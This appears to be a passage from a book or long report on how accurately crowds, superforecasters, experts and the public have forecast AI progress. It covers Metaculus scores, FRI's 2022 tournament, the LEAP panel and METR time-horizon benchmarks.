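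Metaculus analysed all its resolved questions about AI in reply to a claim that its performance on yes/no questions was "near chance". On 64 yes/no questions, with forecasts from 2,052 users, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. The critics had calculated a worse score for the Community Prediction, 0.237, using only some of the questions.

The two sides also disagreed about how good a score of 0.207 is. The crowd's error was only about 17% lower than that of someone who always says 50%, but how low a forecaster can score depends on how uncertain the questions are. If the best available estimate for a question is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% will score 0.21 on average (0.3 × 0.7) and can't improve on that without more information. When Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd answering the same 64 questions, it scored worse than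 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

The Metaculus crowd did better than chance, as Metaculus says, but that is easy when most events of some kind don't happen, as the 2016 milestones showed. A harder test is to compare the crowd with a formula that uses only how often similar events have happened. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo did this, using a different scoring method. The crowd beat the formula by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 on all questions. So the crowd knew something about AI, but its advantage was about 30% smaller than on all questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or the users may have known less about them.

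Metaculus did better on questions that ask for a number or a date. The score for each of these is the average Brier score across many yes/no questions derived from it ("Will the value be below 10? Below 11?"). On 88 questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for someone who thought every value in the permitted range equally likely. Hardly anyone would think that, so this baseline is also easy to beat.

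The crowd's forecasts of human-level AI were much less steady. Alexander follows a Metaculus question about an AI that can, among other things, pass a school admissions test, play video games and hold a conversation. The crowd's forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose again by about 15 years, and dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google described a larger language model called PaLM. Some users defended the last change by arguing that PaLM had confirmed that bigger models kept improving. Others thought the crowd should have known this already. If the newer forecast was about right, the crowd's forecast three years earlier had been wrong by about 25 years.

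We can't determine from Metaculus whether laypeople forecast AI better than researchers do. Some of its users work in AI, including an OpenAI employee whom Alexander quotes on the changing date. The analysis doesn't separate users by profession, and no group of researchers answered the same 64 questions at the same time.

A much larger study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, analyzed about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, covering 12 subject areas. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but crowds consistently overestimated or underestimated the chances in some areas with serious consequences. EconoTimes doesn't name those areas or give a separate result for AI or technology, so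 here too the good overall calibration can't be assumed to hold for AI.

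## The first scored contest between experts and superforecasters, 2022 to 2025

Unlike those records, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had AI experts and skilled outsiders forecast the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock and Karger help to run, held it in 2022. FRI mainly wanted both groups' estimates of the chance that AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change would kill much or all of humanity. But it also asked dozens of questions about the next few years, and by mid-2025 enough of them had resolved to compare the groups' accuracy.

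### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post by Hadshar and FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the numbers. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, and some studied existential risk in general. Only a minority were AI experts. Of the 59 who answered a survey after the tournament, 23 specialized in AI.

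The forecasting had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the two kinds of team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing, and they produced more than five million words. FRI gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful, and it rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For questions about 2050 or 2100 it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly guessing what other participants will forecast. The idea is that if the others think carefully, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right answer yourself. But this method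 also rewards people for matching a mistake that everyone shares. The scored results don't have this weakness, because FRI compared those forecasts with what happened.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The two groups' scores therefore reflect different outlooks. But the superforecasters had spent months hearing the experts' arguments, so they weren't outsiders working only from the news.

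Taking part was hard work. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on the first version of a single forecast about pandemics. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about advanced AI.

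FRI also collected forecasts from a separate sample of educated members of the public. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described them as people "we just found on the internet". Their estimates of extinction risk changed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded.

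### A tie overall

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the tournament's scores in September 2025. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Other accounts give 59 questions, probably because they count each deadline separately.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost identical scores. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a person from the middle of the field to about the 57th percentile.

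The public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the participants had four months, teammates and prizes, while the public answered a survey. FRI also chose the public sample without looking for people who followed AI or any of the other subjects, so the result is weak evidence of how an interested layperson would have done.

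Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Tetlock had found the same thing about political experts twenty years earlier. FRI attributes the result partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule would have failed badly on a question like the MATH benchmark, where scores rose very fast.

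Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than belonging to either group did. When FRI took the median of the participants' forecasts for each question, accuracy improved by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat extrapolating the trend. Taking the median couldn't correct the underestimates of AI progress because nearly everyone made them.

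### The AI questions

FRI reports the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. Two used MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks from Steinhardt's contests, and a third used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

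| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four. Steinhardt had provisionally ranked this tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters in 2023, and these results support his ranking. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he thought the overall results would be muddled, but that experts might turn out more accurate on AI, where things were moving faster.

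Neither group did well, though. The Olympiad question mostly compares two groups that were both nearly sure no AI would reach gold in time. The experts' Brier score is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835, and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had reached gold in time, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005. By giving the higher probability, the experts won by 0.12, and they would have lost by less than 0.01 if no AI had reached gold.

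The groups' expectations were closer than the table suggests. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes FRI's original report as finding "little or no separation" between the groups on the same three benchmarks for 2030. Two people can give the same median forecast for a score but different probabilities of an extreme result. If both expect 70% on a test, but one sees a 20% chance of a score above 90% and the other sees 7%, the first will prove more accurate if the score is 95%. The experts may have won by being less sure of themselves, which is the opposite of what most earlier research on experts would predict.

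The superforecasters' forecast of AI spending also soon proved too low. They predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, while the AI experts predicted about $65 million. By mid-2023, a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Karger expected the experts' figure to prove too low as well, but by less.

### How experts can lead on AI and tie overall

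Four questions out of 38 have little weight in an average. As a rough illustration, we can treat each of the four as a yes/no event that happened and compute Brier scores from the table. The experts average 0.584 and the superforecasters 0.819, so the experts' total lead on the four questions is about 0.94. The superforecasters would cancel that lead if they scored 0.028 better on each of the other 34 questions. FRI's own scoring is different, but small advantages on many questions can cancel a large lead on a few under any method that averages over subjects.

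The overall tie also compares one group of superforecasters with several groups of experts, because each expert counts as a domain expert only on questions in their own field. The scores could still tie overall if the AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts were less accurate.

There are signs that this happened. On green technology both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off:

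| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. So the AI experts may have led because people who choose a field tend to expect a lot from it, as AI Impacts argued about AGI researchers, rather than because they knew more about AI. A group like that will beat more cautious forecasters whenever its field advances quickly for a few years. The two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they make it harder to attribute the AI experts' accuracy to their knowledge.

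The four AI questions are also closely related. Two are about competition mathematics, and all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it (last column of the first table), so that result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But if all four happened for the same reason, the other three add almost nothing to the first, and the combined evidence is somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which should change few people's minds. The true figure lies between these extremes, probably nearer the low end.

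It is also unclear how many AI experts answered the benchmark questions. Only five to nine of them answered the tournament's questions about human-level AI. If a similar number answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusually bold people could have produced much of the experts' lead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, states that researchers still need to track which kinds of forecaster predict AI best.

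### What they forecast about human-level AI

The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which avoided a long definition. This makes the question easy to resolve, but the answer depends on one man's judgement. FRI also asked about "advanced AI", meaning a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge who is trying to catch it out, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

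| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 46% | 20.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 87% | 74.8% |
| Median year of "advanced AI" | 2046 | 2060 |
| Median year by which an AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |

The AI experts expected everything sooner. But Hadshar reports that only five of them answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the one about advanced AI, compared with about thirty superforecasters on each. Five people are too few to represent a field in which AI Impacts has surveyed thousands.

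The discussions also affected the groups differently. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the spread among AI experts roughly tripled, though in a group of five, one person changing their mind could have caused this.

Teams that expected late dates argued that making models bigger might stop producing progress, that training data might run short, and that the last steps to general intelligence might be the hardest. They also pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI, including some of Kurzweil's, had been wrong. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Those who expected earlier dates pointed to recent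 progress. The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out.

The Bostrom question for 2030 will be the first of these to resolve. If he hasn't affirmed AGI by then, the superforecasters' 1% will earn a better Brier score than the experts' 9% (0.0001 against 0.0081, where lower is better). If he has, the experts will score better (0.83 against 0.98). The experts' forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is above 5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. But we can't work out the true chance from one outcome, and a "no" would favour the superforecasters even if the true chance had been 9%.

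Participants' answers weren't very consistent, either. In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked about AGI again with a stricter definition, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as much as such AI would. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, and the median AI expert 20%. The change in definition could explain why these numbers were lower than the earlier ones, but the forecasts of economic growth were inconsistent with each other. FRI asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, once by 2070 and once by 2100. The median AI expert gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100, although the chance can't fall when the deadline is later. The superforecasters made the same mistake by a smaller margin, with 3.8% and 3%. They seem to have been more careful with probabilities, as one would expect, but that didn't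 make their benchmark forecasts accurate.

### Accuracy now and beliefs about later

FRI had hoped that short-run scores would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The choice between the two groups' forecasts greatly changes the results of Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered plagues.

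FRI divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants whose forecasts for the years to 2025 were most accurate were no more or less worried about AI than the rest.

Karger had expected this. When he compared the people most and least worried about AI, their forecasts for the next few years were surprisingly similar, and people who make the same forecast get the same score. In a later project, FRI brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about the risk from AI, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. The worried group put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together, and expected the best one to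 narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

The two sides in that group of 22 agreed that there was roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon, much as Vinge and More had. A forecaster's record on benchmarks may help us judge their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but it helps very little in judging their forecasts of whether a singularity will follow.

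### Were the superforecasters the wrong people to ask?

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, gives several reasons to discount the XPT superforecasters. They earned their title by predicting political events a few months ahead, which may be poor preparation for forecasting a new technology over decades. They didn't know much about AI, they made their forecasts before ChatGPT, and their forecasts of computing have already proved wrong.

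Hadshar and FRI concede that there is only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long-range questions or events unlike anything in the past. McCluskey describes arguing with one participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. The man reconsidered when McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work on the subject, but McCluskey suspected that he had similar doubts that never came up.

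But most of the 38 questions weren't about elections or foreign leaders. Superforecasters matched the specialists on a set that included hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so their skill seems to extend beyond politics. The objection must then be that AI in particular is different, and the main evidence for that is the same four related questions.

The objection to the superforecasters' computing forecasts also applies to most of the experts, who forecast very low growth in spending too. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%, and the experts' 6% to 20%, though the expert figures include experts in other fields.

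The experts also did not necessarily build AI. McCluskey, who met only a small share of the participants, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about the risks of AI as any expert he dealt with. FRI's analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, so someone who studied AI policy could presumably qualify as an expert. If so, the tournament mainly compared superforecasters with people who write about AI, and is weaker evidence about AI researchers than the label "expert" suggests. McCluskey, who followed AI closely and had a strong forecasting record, was arguably a better example of an interested layperson than anyone in the public sample.

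*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill at forecasting one subject doesn't necessarily carry over to another, but that experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about AI researchers.

The natural test would be to ask superforecasters who have studied AI. One such group, Samotsvety, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% in January 2023, using a definition based on a demanding Turing test. The XPT superforecasters had put it at 1% and the AI experts at 9%. But Samotsvety's members had chosen to study AI because it interested them, and they answered after ChatGPT came out, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from what they had learned.

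## Experts, superforecasters and the public on one panel, 2025 to 2026

The 2022 tournament had only a handful of AI experts on some questions, and it closed a month before ChatGPT came out. In June 2025 FRI began a larger project that avoids both problems, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Roughly every month, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public answers the same five or six new questions about AI. FRI plans to continue for at least three years.

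### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. FRI wanted people a policymaker would consult, so it invited highly cited authors, contributors to the largest AI models, economists who study technology, and staff of think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Fewer than half of the experts are computer scientists or industry staff, so "expert" here is again broader than "AI researcher".

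The 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team. The public sample has about 1,400 people, most of them engaged participants in FRI's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. FRI weights their answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income, education and political party. Weighting can't make the participants typical in every way, since people who finish a long forecasting study are probably more comfortable with probabilities than most. FRI also didn't pick them for an interest in AI, so they aren't a sample of interested laypeople.

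Only about 7% of the 4,013 experts on FRI's lists completed a survey. Those who did were twice as likely as the invitees to have ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%) and less than half as likely to work at a leading AI laboratory (8% against 18%). FRI reports that giving less weight to respondents with ties to effective altruism and more to laboratory staff barely changes the results. This weighting can't correct for differences FRI didn't measure, such as any difference in views between laboratory staff who completed the survey and those who didn't.

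The median superforecaster also spent longer on each survey, 90 minutes compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters earn up to $1,000 a year, half as much as experts, and the public gets $8 a survey. There are also prizes for accuracy. If superforecasters end up with the best scores, the extra time they spent may be part of the reason.

### Computer scientists and economists gave similar forecasts

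If optimists are more likely to go into AI, computer scientists and industry staff should expect faster progress than economists do. Murphy and colleagues looked for such differences among four types of expert, using 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant more progress. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%), while chance alone would produce about 20.

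The other 12 are weak evidence of a real difference. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, with several dates or probabilities for each, so a few bold forecasters in one group could produce several significant results. But each group is also small enough that a modest difference could go undetected. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result provides little evidence about the companies whose staff supposedly expect the most from AI.

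This is somewhat weak evidence against the idea that working on AI makes people expect it sooner, or that people who expect it sooner go to work on it. The second idea could still be true, because many of the economists and policy researchers had also chosen AI as their subject.

Experts within each group disagree a great deal. FRI asked for the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more. Across all questions that let people give a range, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

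Only 37% of the spread in the public's forecasts came from people's own uncertainty, so their ranges were narrow compared with how much they disagreed with one another. This may be a sign of overconfidence, but only resolved questions can confirm it.

### Where the three groups differ

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters expected less than the experts in 26% and more in 4%, and the rest showed no detectable difference. Part of the contrast comes from sample size, because a gap that is statistically significant with 1,400 people may not be with 60.

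Murphy and colleagues also compared forecasts from randomly chosen pairs of people, a measure that doesn't depend on sample size. When an expert is paired with a member of the public, the expert is more often the one who expects faster progress, by a modest 16 percentage points, or about 58% to 42% if we ignore ties. The expert's margin over a superforecaster is also modest, at about 10 points.

The table gives median forecasts from several surveys. The first two rows come from Murphy and colleagues. The next two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the survey of November and December 2025. The last row comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the survey of May and June 2026.

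| Question | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| Capacity of very large data centres at the end of 2030, in gigawatts | 83 | 86 | 92 |
| Three companies with five or fewer full-time employees are each worth $10 billion | 2031 | 2033 | 2032 |
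| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 35% | 70% | 62% |

No group expected the fastest progress on every question. Superforecasters expected fewer driverless taxis than even the public did, but their forecast for the share of AI-discovered drugs was almost twice the experts'. The public expected slower progress on most questions, but gave the earliest date for a tiny company to be worth $10 billion.

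One possible reason for this exception to the usual order is that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had talked publicly about ten-person companies worth a billion dollars. But an AI disaster is at least as familiar an idea, and the public thought it half as likely as the superforecasters did. The exception is also small, since the dates for tiny companies are only two years apart and the median forecaster in every group gave a 5% chance of three such companies by the end of 2027.

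### A question that asked what the panel would say

In another early result, the public seemed to expect faster progress than experts did. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI through 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the average member of the public 26%.

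FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than asking for that chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake and shows how much it can matter.

Suppose, using numbers from titotal's example, that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. FRI scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by the chance of each case, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is higher than her 23% probability of rapid progress. If FRI scored by the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

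By the same reasoning, if the experts had followed the question exactly and shared her view of the panel, an answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Probably few of them did this calculation. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted he had misread it. People who missed the wording presumably gave their own probability, so the 23% combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions. Those proportions could be different for the public, which could explain its extra three points, so the gap is poor evidence that laypeople expect faster progress.

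The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now report the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas FRI can count the panel's votes and score forecasts of them. He also pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on several other pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but thought FRI should also ask people directly for their probabilities, even if it can't score them.

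The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other objection, that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. The Metaculus crowd didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panelists who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes can still only choose "slow". Murphy and colleagues described that scenario as a plateau close to current abilities, which doesn't fit well with its household robots. Calling it "slow" may also have led people to treat a fairly ambitious forecast as the minimum.

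### AGI by 2050, if the panel agrees

In LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that person does.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

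The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most LEAP panelists will agree such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The institute's summary gives no date for the public.

The median date is earlier because it assumes that AGI will happen at some point. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever happening, and a 50% chance of happening by 2050 if it ever does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. Her overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This is only a rough guide because it treats the medians as if they came from one person, but it suggests that a headline saying experts expect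 AGI by 2050 is about seven years too early.

FRI again asked what panelists will say, this time as a probability, which is harder to misread. The date could still differ from a forecaster's own date for AGI, because someone who expects AGI in 2042 might think the panel will need a few more years to agree. A footnote in the summary also gives a stricter definition, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

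The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That should be harder to achieve than AGI as LEAP defines it, which excludes physical work and allows the system to cost five times as much as a person. The LEAP panel's mix of professions is unlikely to explain its later date, since its computer scientists had given much the same forecasts as everyone else on earlier questions. Question wording probably explains part of the difference, as it did within AI Impacts' own surveys.

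In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected "advanced AI" 14 years later than the AI experts did, but on LEAP they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts. The definitions differ, and three years is small compared with the 26 years between the median expert's 25% and 75% dates. Still, the superforecasters no longer look more cautious than the experts on this subject.

### Eight-hour tasks

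METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures their progress in software by a "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how each system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. A system with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

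When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. FRI asked how long it would be at the end of 2026, and when it would reach eight hours.

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups almost agree about 2026, but their dates for an eight-hour horizon differ by up to nine years. The horizon has to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes one and a quarter more doublings, and the median expert expects that to take more than three years. After 2026, each doubling takes about 15 months on the superforecasters' figures and more than seven years on the public's. These are medians from two questions, and the same person need not have given both, but every group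 seems to expect progress to slow down a lot almost immediately after 2026.

They may be right, because data or computing power could run short, or METR could struggle to find enough long tasks to test. But Murphy and colleagues thought the horizon was probably growing between fourfold and tenfold a year. If the 80% horizon grows even fourfold a year from its level in May 2026, it will pass eight hours in early 2027. In that case, the superforecasters' date will be the closest of the three groups', though still too late.

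### Superforecasters move towards the experts

The April 2026 survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at 10. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents many times the impact of the one below.

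| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them, while the gap between the experts and the public widened. In 2022, superforecasters and experts argued for four months and ended about as far apart as they began. Watching AI improve for nine months seems to have had more effect. But individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a full level and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

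Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the reputation of superforecasters, thinks FRI can overstate their enthusiasm. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objects to describing superforecasters' views on when AI will match them at forecasting as "bullish", and argues that FRI's full report is more nuanced than its summary.

Some later questions separate how fast AI will improve from how much difference the improvement will make. In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to assume a particular scenario and forecast its effects. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer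 deaths with rapid progress, but the difference between their two scenarios was smaller. So experts expect the same AI progress to have larger effects than the other two groups do.

### The first forecasts to meet results

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

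The miss is real, but it rests on very few problems. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. By that count the field went from three solved problems to five, a much smaller gain than from one to five.

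Luck could also have helped. A system that solves such problems 14% of the time would get five or more out of 15 right about once in twenty tries, and one that solves 20% of them would do so about once in six. The question counts the best score by any system, so there are many chances for a lucky result. The answer for 2026 can't now fall below 33%, even if later sets are harder and scores on them are lower. Forecasters could have allowed for all of this when they gave their numbers, but the median expert apparently didn't.

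Two other forecasts from 2025 also look low. The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score was 19% when FRI asked. By the end of 2025 it had passed 40%, less than ten points below the public's forecast for 2030.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few people may have answered after seeing the result.

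FRI plans to compare the groups' accuracy as more questions resolve. The time-horizon forecast for 2026 won't distinguish them much, because the three medians are only half an hour apart. The question about driverless taxis should distinguish them better, because a share near 20% in 2030 would clearly favour the experts, and one near 8% the superforecasters.

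## Laboratory staff, full-time AI forecasters and forecasting machines

Few of the experts on the LEAP panel worked at the leading AI companies. People who work with the newest systems, or who forecast AI as a full-time job, might do better than the panel has so far. Nobody seems to have scored either group against ordinary AI researchers on the same questions. Most of the evidence is public predictions that were checked later, often by the people who made them.

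### What laboratory staff know

Staff at the leading AI companies use new systems before the public does. 80,000 Hours argues that this is a reason not to dismiss the leaders of those companies. It counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, although they have been too optimistic.

Some of what insiders know is very hard for outsiders to find out. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, tried to work out whether any company had carried out a much larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Its best guess, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), was that none had, but it was very uncertain, whereas some employees of those companies would know.

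But an insider's head start may be short. A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and guessed that the public now gets the best coding systems about a month after company staff do. Seeing each model a month or two early should help someone predict next quarter's benchmark scores, but it can't help much in predicting an event in the 2040s.

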